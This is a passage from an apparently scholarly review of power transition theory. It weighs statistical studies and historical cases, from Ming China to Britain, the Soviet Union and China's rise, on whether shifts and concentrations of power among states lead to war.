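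de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, tried to work out why Houweling and Siccama's results had been stronger than Organski and Kugler's. The two tests differed in method, in their measure of power and in which states they counted as major powers. De Soysa and colleagues repeated the later test with the Correlates of War index and with gross domestic product, and also changed the list of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but its strength depended heavily on the measure and on the cases included. So the link between overtaking and war among great powers has survived several attempts at replication, but nobody should treat a figure such as 46% as a stable estimate of the risk. These replications also reuse many of the same wars, so they check the measurements more than they add new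 evidence.

### Concentration of power in the whole system

All of these tests compare pairs of states. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey had earlier asked whether the great powers fight more when a few of them hold most of the power, which is closer to the question Waltz and Gilpin debated. Their *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972) compared how unevenly the great powers shared the world's capabilities between 1820 and 1965 with how much war they fought.

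In the nineteenth century, the great powers fought more when power was more concentrated, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But in the twentieth, they fought less when it was more concentrated, as defenders of preponderance would expect. Both patterns are largely lost when data from the two centuries are combined.

There were too few great-power wars in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to show that world politics worked differently after about 1900. The two world wars dominate the twentieth-century figures, and they happened when power was fairly evenly spread. During the long peace after 1945, two countries were far ahead of the rest, but they also had nuclear weapons.

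The concentration measure also can't distinguish one dominant state from two. It measures how far the great powers' shares of their combined strength depart from equality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of five great powers has 40% and the others have 15% each, the score is about 0.25. If two have 32% each and the other three have 12% each, the score is almost the same. Gilpin would describe the first system as having a hegemon and the second as having two rivals at parity, so a study based on this measure can't test his theory.

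Houweling and Siccama suggested combining the two levels. In their view, overtaking makes war more likely between a particular pair of states, while a lack of concentrated power makes the war more likely to spread, because no state is strong enough to stop it. They contrasted Britain's hesitation in July 1914 with its behaviour in 1875, when it joined Russia in warning Germany against further expansion at France's expense. By their figures, Britain's share of power in both 1914 and 1939 was lower than at any earlier time since 1816.

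The idea is plausible and resembles Kindleberger's account of a financial panic that no lender stops, but the evidence for it is weak. Britain's relative power had been falling for decades, so most years in the early twentieth century would have set a new low, and it is not surprising that a war broke out in one of them. Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 did not spread to every great power, so they would make a better test of whether concentration was higher when wars stayed small.

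### From great powers to every pair of states

Because great-power wars are rare, researchers can study wars among all states instead. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and compared several possible causes of war at once. He found that six conditions made war more likely, listed here from most to least important: the two states were neighbours, were not allies, lacked an advanced economy, lacked democratic government, had no overwhelming difference in power, and included a major power.

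Overwhelming preponderance was therefore associated with peace, as Organski argued, but it ranked fifth of the six factors. Bremer concluded that researchers might have their priorities badly wrong, and that the idealists, who trusted in democracy and prosperity, might have a better prescription for peace than the realists. His result also provides little evidence on whether a 10% lead is safer than none, because it concerns pairs in which one state is so much stronger that a war would hardly be a contest.

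*The Balance of Power and War* estimates, for the years up to 2014, how much power matters compared with geography. The odds that one country will start an armed confrontation with another in a given year are about 23 times as high if the two are neighbours, and about three times as high if at least one is a major power. A country ten times as strong as the other has only about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than if the two were equally strong.

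A factor that barely changes the risk of war in one year can still matter, because yearly risks add up. If a pair of states has a one in a thousand chance of war each year, doubling that risk raises the chance of war over two decades from about 2% to about 4%, which would matter a great deal if both had nuclear weapons. However, the estimated effect of the power ratio is much smaller than a doubling.

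Neither of these studies measured whether the states accepted the existing order, which Organski thought essential. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, Lemke and Werner (1996) tried to measure this by treating an extraordinary military build-up as a sign that a state was committed to changing or defending the status quo. They used Lemke's regional hierarchies to add minor powers to the great-power cases. War was significantly more likely when a challenger had reached parity with the leading state in its hierarchy and was building up its forces faster than the leader.

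Using an unusual military build-up to measure a challenger's dissatisfaction avoids the circular reasoning of judging it by whether the state went to war, since the arming comes first. But governments also arm because they expect to be attacked or have already decided to fight, so a build-up may predict war simply because it is preparation for war. Copeland's theory suggests that a state could also arm because it fears decline, without wanting to rewrite the rules. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of dissatisfaction that does not involve preparing to fight, such as a government's public demands or its votes in international organisations.

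In *Regions of War and Peace*, Lemke (2002) studied Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. He found that parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in all four regions, but to different degrees, and thought that differences in economic and political development likely explained the variation. This is encouraging for the theory, but an estimate from one region may not apply to another. If development changes how strongly parity is related to war, a result from South America is a poor basis for predicting relations between two rich nuclear powers.

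Regional tests also require a decision about which states can seriously threaten each other. Lemke estimated how a country's power declines with distance, based on how many miles a day an army could travel over the terrain. His sources for travel speeds included missionaries' records. The method is careful, but any cut-off will produce awkward cases. For example, Lemke put China and India in separate hierarchies because of the Himalayas, but the two fought a war across those mountains in 1962.

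In *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a student thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fogg (2009) raised that example and replaced the regional boundaries with a sliding scale based on power and distance. Using more than 571,000 observations from 1821 to 2001, Fogg found that faster shifts in power made war more likely and that the dissatisfied state usually did not provoke the war. Both findings fit Copeland and the bargaining models better than they fit Organski. The study of neighbours and major powers in *Commitment Problems* also found that larger shifts went with slightly more disputes.

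These tests have less evidence behind them than the huge number of observations suggests. The Correlates of War project lists only about 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and most of the observations record a peaceful year between two countries that had no reason to fight. Observations of the same two countries in successive years, such as France and Germany in 1911 and 1912, are also not independent. Adding more quiet years makes the estimates look more precise but adds little information about what causes wars.

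### Does parity only reflect how states began?

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, made a more basic objection to these large studies. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when Spain's American empire broke up or when European powers left Africa. Neighbours that become independent at about the same time usually start at similar levels of development and then develop similarly, so they are likely to be similar in strength. They may also fight for reasons unrelated to strength, such as unsettled borders.

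Combining different kinds of pairs can make parity look dangerous even when it has no effect. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 80 of 100 young neighbouring pairs are at parity, and that each of the 100 has a 10% chance of a dispute in a given year, whether or not it is at parity. Among 100 older or more distant pairs, only 20 are at parity, and each of the 100 has a 2% chance. If a researcher combines the two groups, pairs at parity have an average risk of 8.4% and unequal pairs 3.6%, only because most pairs at parity are young neighbours and most unequal pairs are not.

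Gibler tested this with several indicators of the conditions under which states had entered the international system. Each indicator alone removed the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. He also found no relationship between parity and war over the same period.

The general link between parity and conflict does not prove that equality is dangerous, because geography and shared history could also explain it. Bremer found that being neighbours mattered more than anything else he measured. Controlling for whether two states share a border is not enough to rule out these explanations if new neighbours differ from old ones.

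Gibler also credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with pointing out that unequal states and coalitions fight most wars. By itself this doesn't count against Organski, because most pairs of states are unequal. If 90% of pairs were unequal and fought 70% of the wars, each equal pair would still be nearly four times as likely to fight as each unequal one. The relevant measure is the rate of war in each group, which Gibler's main tests address.

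Power transition theorists have a good reply, based on Gibler's finding that differences in capability change very little over time. If that is right, overtakings are rare, and a study of all pairs is mostly a study of states whose relative position never changes. Organski and Kugler found no major wars in their cases of parity without overtaking, so they had no reason to expect war between two small neighbours of equal and unchanging strength. Gibler's result therefore does little to weaken the claim about overtaking among great powers. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer use Bremer's result, or any other finding about static parity, to support power transition theory. The remaining evidence is largely the small set of great-power cases that the larger studies were supposed to improve on.

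If the conditions of a state's birth largely determine its strength relative to its neighbours, a model that controls for those conditions has little variation in power left to study and may miss a real effect of parity. The most informative cases would be pairs of states that began under similar conditions and later grew apart in power, or began far apart and became equal, but by Gibler's own account there are not many.

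### An index that barely predicts who wins

Nearly all of these studies assume that the ratio of two countries' index scores helps predict who would win a war. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested this assumption in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) and found that the ratio predicted how militarised disputes ended barely better than guessing did.

They then built a replacement from the same raw data. As *The Balance of Power and War* explains, they entered the components of the index as separate predictors and combined several machine-learning methods to estimate each side's chance of winning. The ordinary index treats a percentage point of the world's steel as equal to a percentage point of its soldiers, in both 1850 and 1990. Their method could give some resources more weight than others and let the importance of each depend on the rest. The new score predicted outcomes far better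 than the old ratio.

We should expect some of the old ratio's failure. If one side would obviously win, the other will usually give in before a dispute begins, so the disputes that do happen are the ones whose outcomes are hard to predict. Many also end in stalemate, which is hard to predict from any measure of strength. But Carroll and Kenkel's score predicted the outcomes of the same disputes much better, so a good part of the failure must be due to the index.

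A bad measure of power doesn't favour either side of the debate. Random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, so power could matter more than the tiny effects in the large studies suggest. Gibler's failure to find an effect of parity could also partly reflect the index he used. But some of the index's errors are systematic. It gives a lot of weight to population and heavy industry, so some apparent overtakings may only reflect the growth of a large, poor country that could not yet have fought its rival on equal terms.

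Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat a test by William Reed and colleagues (2008) of the idea that war depends on the gap between power and benefits. The original test used the standard ratio. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much stronger than the other. Powell's model predicts this pattern, which fits neither the claim that parity causes war nor the claim that it keeps the peace.

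This is probably the most useful lead in the statistical literature, though it depends on measuring benefits, which is even harder than measuring power. The evidence also comes from disputes of all sizes among all kinds of states. Carroll and Kenkel's data include few cases of one great power overtaking another, and improving the index would not add more.

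## Historical cases in which one great power overtook another

Great powers have overtaken one another so rarely that researchers can examine each case and ask whether leaders acted for the reasons the theories give. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, drew up the best-known list of candidate cases. He calls the danger of war in such cases the "Thucydides Trap", after Thucydides's judgement that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017), describes sixteen rivalries over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war.

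### How Allison counted

Allison's team relied on historians' judgements. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they searched general histories and books by Gilpin and Levy for competition between rising and ruling powers, then checked each case against specialist accounts. Where historians disagreed, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They set no numerical threshold for "rising" or "ruling" because researchers have no agreed measure of national power.

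The team argued that selection bias was not a problem because they had tried to include every case, not a sample. That holds only if the list is complete, which nobody can check without a fixed rule for what counts as a rising power. Historians also write more about rivalries that led to great wars than about those that faded away, so a list drawn from their books may well contain too many wars. *harvard v nyu*, a web page comparing the project with a replication at New York University, shows how easily the list can change. The replication had 21 cases but excluded three from its calculation because religion or dynastic succession had driven the conflict.

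The case file also includes rising states that threatened to displace a ruling power without overtaking it. By its own account, the Dutch kept their lead in trade and at sea throughout their wars with England, and the Crimean War revealed that Russia had been much weaker than its rivals feared. These cases may show that fear of a rising state leads to war, but they can't show what happens when one state overtakes another.

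The total of twelve wars means little unless we know how often great powers fought anyway. Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), reports that the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the time in the eighteenth, and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. Two leading seventeenth-century states that were rivals for several decades would probably have fought even if their relative power had never changed. Twelve of Allison's fourteen rivalries before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two since then did. One of those two is the rise of reunified Germany relative to Britain and France. An article in Defense One (2018) attributes the peace in that case largely to all three countries' reliance on the United States for their security.

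### Why Lebow and Valentino found so few

*Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) found that one great power rarely overtook another. When this did happen, it was usually peaceful, and it was more often the result of a war than the cause. The paper also found that no state had dominated the European or international system long enough to arrange it to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers.

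Much of the disagreement comes from measuring power as a country's output multiplied by its population, which in effect counts population twice. A country with four times its rival's population would draw level with only a sixteenth of the rival's income per head, whereas matching the rival's total output would take a quarter. This measure puts Russia first from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895, and puts China ahead of the United States from the 1980s. Britain never comes first. The last two changes at the top involved no war between the two states, but hardly anyone at the time thought that Russia led the world in 1890 or that China did in 1990.

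Lebow recognised the problem, so he used contemporaries' perceptions to decide which states were dominant when counting wars. By his coding, France was dominant from 1659 to 1815 and the United States has been since 1917, with no dominant power in between. He classed Germany after 1871 as an established great power. The First World War therefore could not count as a war between a rising and a dominant power, although it is one of the most important cases for both Allison and Organski.

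Lebow found only two wars between rising and dominant powers since 1648: the war France and England fought against Spain in the 1650s, and the fighting between China and the United States in Korea. Allison treats Korea as a proxy war within a peaceful Soviet-American rivalry. Lebow's count is probably too low even by his own definitions. He classed the Austrian Habsburgs as a rising power until 1714, and they fought dominant France in three of Louis XIV's wars. He seems to leave these wars out because neither state began them by attacking the other.

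Lebow and Valentino's point about cause and effect is harder to dismiss. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, one of the twelve wars Allison counts, turned Prussia and its neighbours into a united Germany with the strongest army on the continent. But an earlier, much smaller shift in power had helped cause the war. Prussia had already caught up with France in iron and steel, and French leaders went to war partly to stop it from rising further.

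### Chan's critique

Steve Chan argues in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) that both Allison and Organski's school leave too little room for leaders' choices. He also argues that they assume without evidence that dominant states defend the existing rules and rising ones want to overturn them. He fears that officials who expect a rising state to be hostile will treat it as an enemy and so make it one.

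In *Roundtable XII-2*, a collection of reviews by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), Jack Levy called Chan's book the most thorough critique of Allison to date. He agreed that researchers should use evidence, not definitions, to determine which states were satisfied. But he rejected Chan's claim that the United States' overtaking of Britain is the only clear case in history, because England had replaced the Dutch as the leading commercial and naval power, and France had replaced Spain as the leading power on the continent. He also thought Chan was wrong to treat the peace between Britain and the United States as evidence against Organski, who expected war only if the rising state was dissatisfied.

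In the same collection, Patrick Rhamey defended power transition theory by arguing that parity and dissatisfaction make war more likely but never certain. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it means that no single overtaking, peaceful or violent, can confirm or refute it. Individual cases are more useful for checking whether a theory correctly predicts which state attacks, when and why. The theories differ on these points in the three best-documented cases.

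| Theory | Germany and Britain before 1914 | The United States and Britain | The Soviet Union and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski | War, because a dissatisfied Germany was passing Britain | Peace, if the United States accepted the existing rules | Peace, because Soviet output stayed well behind |
| Copeland | War begun by the strongest army in Europe once its leaders foresaw decline | Peace, because Britain lacked the military superiority to attack | Danger whenever either side foresaw a steep decline |
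| Balance-of-power theory | War if one state grew too strong for its neighbours to check | British efforts to arm or find allies against the United States | Peace while the two were roughly equal |
| Allison | War likely | War likely | War likely |

### Germany's two rivalries before 1914

Between 1860 and 1913, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% to 14.8%, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Germany made half as much steel as Britain before unification and twice as much by 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted Germany to be a "World Power" and thought it needed a great navy. His admirals hoped a large fleet would win Britain's respect, but the British responded by building more ships and moving closer to France and Russia. So far, Germany looks like Organski's dissatisfied challenger.

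The timing fits less well. Levy points out that the naval race was largely over by 1912, when Germany turned its attention back to the continent and relations with Britain improved. War came two years later, as the rivalry that Organski's followers stress was easing.

By then German leaders were more worried about Russia, which had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and the unrest that followed. In 1913 Russia announced a huge expansion of its army, which observers expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. France was paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed that Russia would need six weeks, long enough for the German army to defeat France and then turn east. Levy adds that German leaders feared having to fight Russia and France at once after the plan had stopped working, rather than a war against Russia alone.

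The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later said his generals believed in July 1914 that they could still win but would not be able to in 1916, once Russia had finished its railways (quoted in Chan 2014, *So What About a Power Shift?*).

After a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which attacked Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and France. Britain entered the war when Germany threatened to crush France and take control of the coast facing England. As Organski would expect, Britain was fairly content with the existing order and Germany was not, but Copeland's theory better explains why Germany fought. Levy thinks balance-of-power theory is a better starting point for explaining both world wars than the idea that they were contests for global leadership, since Britain fought to prevent one state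 from dominating the continent.

Lebow argues instead that Austrian and German leaders fought mainly for honour and standing. His best evidence is that the Austrian chief of staff sent most of his troops against Serbia even though Russia was the greater threat, which makes little sense if Austria's main concern was security. Honour probably explains Austria's behaviour better than Germany's, since it does not explain why German generals thought 1914 was a better year for war than 1916.

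Russia's behaviour before the First World War is hard to explain with Copeland's theory. A state that is gaining on its rivals should avoid trouble and wait, but Russia took a fairly hard line. Levy suggests that concern for their reputation and alliances can lead rising states to act this way. Russia risked looking like a useless ally if it did not support Serbia, so it could not simply wait until 1917.

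### How the United States passed Britain in peace

American output overtook Britain's between 1860 and 1880, depending on the estimate. By 1914 the United States used three times as much energy as Britain and made three times as much iron and steel. The two countries had come close to war more than once. In 1861 an American warship stopped a British ship and seized two Confederate envoys, and in 1895 a dispute over Venezuela's border caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. In January 1896 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that a war with America had become "something more than a possibility."

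Power transition theorists argue that the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it was satisfied with the existing order. Levy quotes the 2000 restatement by Tammen and colleagues, who argue that both countries supported that order, had similar institutions and profited from British investment in America, and that the United States kept out of European affairs. This is plausible for the world as a whole, but the United States was much less content in its own hemisphere. It wanted to settle Latin American disputes itself and to control the future Panama Canal, and it pressed claims over Canadian territory and fishing rights. Britain gave way on all of these and got nothing in return.

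British officials had strategic reasons to concede to the United States that did not depend on American goodwill. The Admiralty's rule was to keep as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, but it quietly left the American navy out of the calculation. In 1904 the First Sea Lord wrote that Britain could not escape an overwhelming defeat in a war with the United States, so it was "an utter waste of time to prepare for it." Britain had no potential ally in the Americas and faced more urgent threats closer to home.

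Organski's theory correctly predicts the outcome when the United States overtook Britain, but the evidence for its explanation is mixed. Powell's model fits the case at least as well. American power had grown while Britain still held privileges from an earlier period, and Britain ceded them until each country's privileges matched its power again. Britain did not try to balance against the United States, which is a problem for balance-of-power theory unless it allows that a distant power may be less threatening than a weaker one nearby.

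Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when he thought it could have cut the United States down to "manageable proportions". Xiaolin Duan, in *Power transition in process* (2025), suggests that leading states often miss such chances because they find it hard to tell which country will become a challenger, especially if that country is careful not to antagonise them while it is weak. In 1861 few people in London could have known how large the American economy would be forty years later.

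Britain was not unusual in making concessions. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases since 1870 and found that declining great powers frequently retrenched, reducing their commitments to fit their means, and that this often worked. Their summary for the Belfer Center defines acute decline as a fall in the ranking of great powers by share of world output. The speed of a state's decline explained the extent of its retrenchment better than its domestic politics did. These findings count against Gilpin's view that leaders facing decline have usually chosen war.

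They do not show that decline is safe, though. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of recent books on power transitions, objects that few of the declining states in MacDonald and Parent's later book feared for their survival, so they had little reason to consider preventive war. It also disputes the book's classification of Britain as a retrenching state in 1908, since British naval spending rose every year from 1906 until the First World War. Britain's concessions in the Americas had helped free ships for the rivalry with Germany.

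MacDonald and Parent also found that a declining state retrenches more readily when allies can take over some of its burdens, and less readily if it has been the leading power. Britain had long been the leading naval power, but it could leave the Pacific largely to Japan and the Mediterranean largely to France. A leading state without capable partners would have found it much harder to retrench.

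### The Soviet Union's failed rise and quiet collapse

In 1945 the United States produced about half of the world's output and was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by official figures its economy grew an average of 7% a year between 1950 and 1970. In the 1960s Paul Samuelson projected in his economics textbook, the best-selling one in America, that Soviet output would overtake American output by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union did pass the United States in military spending and in iron and steel production in the early 1970s, but its total output remained far smaller.

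The Soviet Union overtook the United States in steel production and military spending, but not in national output. No war followed. Organski would expect this if power is measured by national output, even though the Soviet Union was clearly dissatisfied. Power transition theorists have good reason to prefer that measure here, because the later Soviet collapse showed that steel and military spending were poor measures of Soviet strength.

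The Cold War peace is harder to explain if leaders act on what they expect. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was catching up, and by Gilpin's reasoning that belief should have been as dangerous as a real overtaking. Yet the United States did not attack before it lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also had a reason to fight. It had an enormous army, a failing economy and only one great rival, and Copeland thinks a declining state in those conditions can attack without being clearly stronger.

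Nuclear weapons are the most likely explanation for Soviet restraint. They made an attack on the United States suicidal and limited what the United States could later take from the Soviet Union. A declining state with thousands of warheads may lose allies and influence, but it need not fear conquest, so staying at peace is less frightening.

Chan argues that Soviet decline came mostly from within, from economic decay, overextension abroad and a loss of faith in the regime. Defeating a foreign rival would not have solved these problems. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, thought their problem was the Russian army, which they could hope to beat.

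The Soviet retreat from eastern Europe was one of the largest in history, and American leaders took advantage of it. According to Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, a rising state has reason to support a declining one that could be useful against a third power. Deborah Welch Larson notes in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* that this can include helping a rival. When there are only two great powers, there is no third one to balance, so the rising state tries to weaken the declining one further, cautiously while it still has strong forces and more boldly once it doesn't.

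*Beyond Theoretical Determinism* reports that Shifrinson found this pattern in American policy, which was moderately predatory towards the Soviet Union at first and intensely so later. If he is correct, Soviet leaders who feared that the United States would exploit their weakness were right, yet they did not fight. The commitment problem existed but was not enough to cause a war between two states with large nuclear arsenals. The review notes that the United States also had little to gain from force, since the Soviet Union was collapsing on its own.

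He and colleagues treat the end of the Cold War as evidence that the distribution of power among great states can change without war. Lemke (1997), in *The Continuation of History*, thought it had greatly reduced the prospect of a major war, as Organski's theory implies, because the leading state no longer had a dissatisfied rival anywhere near parity. The Soviet collapse is good evidence about a challenger that falls behind, but since it left the dominant power further ahead, we can learn little from it about what that power would do if another state passed it.

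### Has China overtaken the United States?

Organski predicted in 1958 that China, then a poor farming country, would become extremely powerful. *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) notes that he was much more cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. Allison's phrase, the "Thucydides Trap," has since entered diplomacy. Lesley Kennedy reports for History.com that in 2015 President Xi Jinping denied that the trap existed, but warned that major powers could create one through repeated miscalculation. When he met President Trump in Beijing in 2026, he asked whether the two countries could "transcend" it. This may ease Chan's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies a little, since leaders can also use talk of a trap to urge caution.

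Scholars still disagree about when China overtook the United States, or whether it has. It happened in the 1980s by Lebow's measure and in the 1990s by the six-resource index used in most statistical studies. At market exchange rates, the American economy is still larger. Chan argues that measures based on size alone overstate China's power.

If China overtook the United States in the 1980s or 1990s, it did so when relations were fairly good, which supports Lebow and Valentino. If it has yet to do so, the most important test of Organski's theory is still to come. The theory gives governments very little guidance about when to worry, because its central event could have happened forty years ago or not at all.

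The regional balance has shifted further than the global one. According to *Beyond Theoretical Determinism*, China had about 350 naval ships in 2020 and the United States about 285, with American ships and bases spread around the world. These counts leave out the ships' size and quality, but China can concentrate its fleet near home. Levy thinks researchers have paid too little attention to cases like this, in which a rising regional power meets a global one. China could become the strongest state in East Asia without being able, or even wanting, to change the rules everywhere else.

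Christopher Layne's *The Shadow of the Past* compares relations between China and the United States to those between Germany and Britain before 1914. If German fear of Russia was the main cause of the First World War, the comparison draws attention to whichever strong state expects to decline. That could be the United States, as its lead in the western Pacific shrinks, or China, whose workforce is ageing and whose leaders may come to believe that their best chance is about to pass.

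Research on peaceful decline gives only limited reason for optimism about the United States and China. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* applies MacDonald and Parent's two conditions and concludes that the United States is unlikely to retrench in East Asia, because it has long been the leading power there and no other great power could take its place. On Shifrinson's reasoning, China would then try to weaken the American position while avoiding a major war. The review probably gives too little weight to America's partners. It described several as drifting away, but the Philippines has since given American forces access to more bases, and Japan has greatly increased its military spending. The review's argument about geography is more convincing. Neither side can easily seize the other's territory across a sea, so both have less to gain from striking first than the land powers of Europe did.

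He and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that nuclear weapons, military technology that favours defence, and the growing influence of smaller states all make a major war between the two countries unlikely. They do not rule out a limited war, possibly over Taiwan. They also accept that their assessment could change if only one state had a decisive offensive weapon, but they think technology spreads too fast for this to be likely soon.

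### Is China dissatisfied?

Chan considers China a mostly status quo power and thought that the United States under Trump was doing more to overturn international rules. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* calls China revisionist because it wants to weaken American alliances and naval dominance near its coast. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to global institutions and the second to military power in the region. China can value its seat at the International Monetary Fund and still want the American navy out of the Taiwan Strait, much as the United States in the 1890s accepted Britain's world order but not its claims in the Americas.

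Leaders' statements are also an unreliable guide. Stacie Goddard, whose book the same review discusses, found that established powers tolerated rising states whose leaders justified their gains by appealing to existing rules. Bismarck, for example, defended Prussia's occupation of Schleswig-Holstein in 1864 by citing international agreements. Within seven years Prussia had also fought Austria and France. The other powers may have believed him, or pretended to because it was convenient.

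Chan recommends that the United States do what Britain did, by reducing its support for Taiwan and accepting Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas. But Britain's concessions were smaller. They involved a remote border, some fishing rights and a canal that nobody had yet built, and they did little to make the United States stronger. Taiwan has 23 million people who would suffer from an American withdrawal, and control of the island would improve China's military position in the western Pacific. Such a concession might satisfy China, or it might make further demands easier to enforce.

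## Historical periods when one state was far stronger than the rest

Organski also claimed that the great powers stay at peace while one state is far stronger than the rest. Imperial China, nineteenth-century Britain and the United States after 1991 can help test this claim, provided that each was as dominant as people say. Cases in which one state overtakes another can't test it, because the leading state has already lost its large advantage by then.

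### China and its neighbours

China under the Ming and Qing dynasties held its lead the longest. Around 1600 its population was roughly ten times Japan's, and the gap with Korea and Vietnam was even larger. The rulers of Korea and Vietnam, and for a time Japan, sent tribute missions that acknowledged the emperor's higher rank. In return they received recognition and access to trade, and China mostly left them to govern themselves.

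The political scientist David Kang argues in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that this arrangement kept the peace very well. He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. China invaded Vietnam in 1407 and occupied it for about twenty years, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592. By Levy's count, Europe's great powers were at war for about 95% of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

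The comparison makes East Asia look more unusual than it was. Its four states formed only six pairs. Only two of those pairs, China with Korea and China with Vietnam, shared a land border, which was the strongest of Bremer's risk factors. Japan could reach the others only by sea, and from the 1630s its rulers cut off most foreign contact. Europe had many more states close together, so it would have had more wars even if each pair had been as peaceful as those in East Asia.

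The total also depends on what counts as China. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, shortly before they conquered China and ruled it as the Qing dynasty. A Qing army entered Vietnam in 1788 and was driven out within months. Counting these three wars would raise the total to only five in nearly five centuries.

China's wars on its northern and western frontiers are stronger evidence against the idea of a Chinese peace. Alastair Iain Johnston reports in *Cultural Realism* (1995) that the Ming fought more than one external war a year on average. In 1449 a Mongol army captured the Ming emperor. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghar state in Central Asia, and war and smallpox killed most of its people.

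Kang accepts that the steppe frontier was violent, and he attributes the contrast with Korea and Vietnam to culture. Korean and Vietnamese elites shared Confucian ideas about rank and saw China's position as legitimate, while the peoples of the steppe did not. This explanation is close to Organski's idea of satisfaction, and it makes China's size less important. China outnumbered the Mongols by even more than it outnumbered the Koreans, so population alone cannot explain why it fought the Mongols so much more.

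A balance-of-power theorist could answer that population is the wrong measure of power. Mongol cavalry was far stronger than one would expect from its numbers, and it could retreat into grassland where a Chinese army soon ran out of food. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang finds that the Ming attacked when strong and turned to defence when weak. If he is right, Confucian restraint did little to hold China back, and its smaller neighbours were safe partly because they had already submitted.

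The Japanese invasion of 1592 fits neither explanation well. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just unified Japan, planned to march through Korea and conquer China. China's far greater power did not deter him, although Chinese troops helped Korea hold out until the Japanese left in 1598.

### Was Britain ever dominant on land?

Britain's lead in the nineteenth century was narrower than China's. CNAS (2017), an American research centre, puts British income per head in 1870 at $3,190, the highest in the world, but O'Brien points out in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession* that Britain's economy was small in global terms. Its advantage was that it turned more of its resources into armed force. Between 1688 and 1815, its real spending on the army and navy rose fifteenfold while its output about tripled. Continental governments could not raise taxes and loans on that scale.

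Britain's strength was mostly at sea, and even there it had limits. Krauthammer writes in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that the next two navies combined equalled Britain's. Britain never dominated Europe on land. In 1880 Russia's armed forces had about twice as many men as Britain's, and France's had about 50% more. Britain also needed much of its army in India.

The Danish crisis of 1863–64 showed the limits of Britain's power on the continent. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than Denmark. Prussia and Austria attacked anyway. Britain had no army that could stop them and no continental ally willing to help, so it stayed out of the war, and Denmark lost Schleswig and Holstein.

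The timing of Europe's wars also counts against the idea that British dominance kept the peace, because the great powers fought one another most often when Britain's industrial lead over the continent was near its greatest. They avoided war with one another from 1815 until the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain itself fought. France then fought Austria in 1859, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. After that, the European great powers did not fight one another again until 1914, even though Britain's lead was shrinking.

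Other explanations fit the first long peace better. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers were exhausted and afraid of revolution, and they met regularly to settle disputes, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. Britain took part in the Concert but did not control it. Its navy may have helped discourage wars overseas between European states, but this is hard to prove because we cannot know which wars would have happened without it.

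While Britain was dominant, it fought many wars against weaker states and peoples, none of which appear in lists of great-power wars. It fought China twice between 1839 and 1860, invaded Afghanistan twice, conquered the Sikh and Zulu states, occupied Egypt in 1882 and ended the century at war with the Boer republics in South Africa.

### Wohlforth's case for American dominance

American dominance after the Soviet collapse is a much clearer test. Krauthammer wrote that the United States spent more on its military than the next twenty countries combined. A decade later, its share was still close to half of the world total, and its navy was stronger than all others put together. Political scientists call a world with only one great power unipolar, and neither Ming China nor Victorian Britain was clearly the only great power of its time.

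In the 1990s most scholars expected other states to restore a balance of power quickly, and many thought a unipolar world would be prone to conflict. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the unipolar world was durable and peaceful. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

Nuno Monteiro quotes Wohlforth's reasoning at length in *Unrest Assured* (2011), the best-known reply. Wohlforth argued that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry with the United States, so none would compete with it for leadership. Secondary powers would gain more by siding with it than by arming against it. The United States also had the means and motive to run alliances that calmed quarrels among other states. If it took sides in a quarrel, everyone would know who was going to win. A large enough lead would therefore remove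 the disagreement about relative strength that Blainey thought caused most wars.

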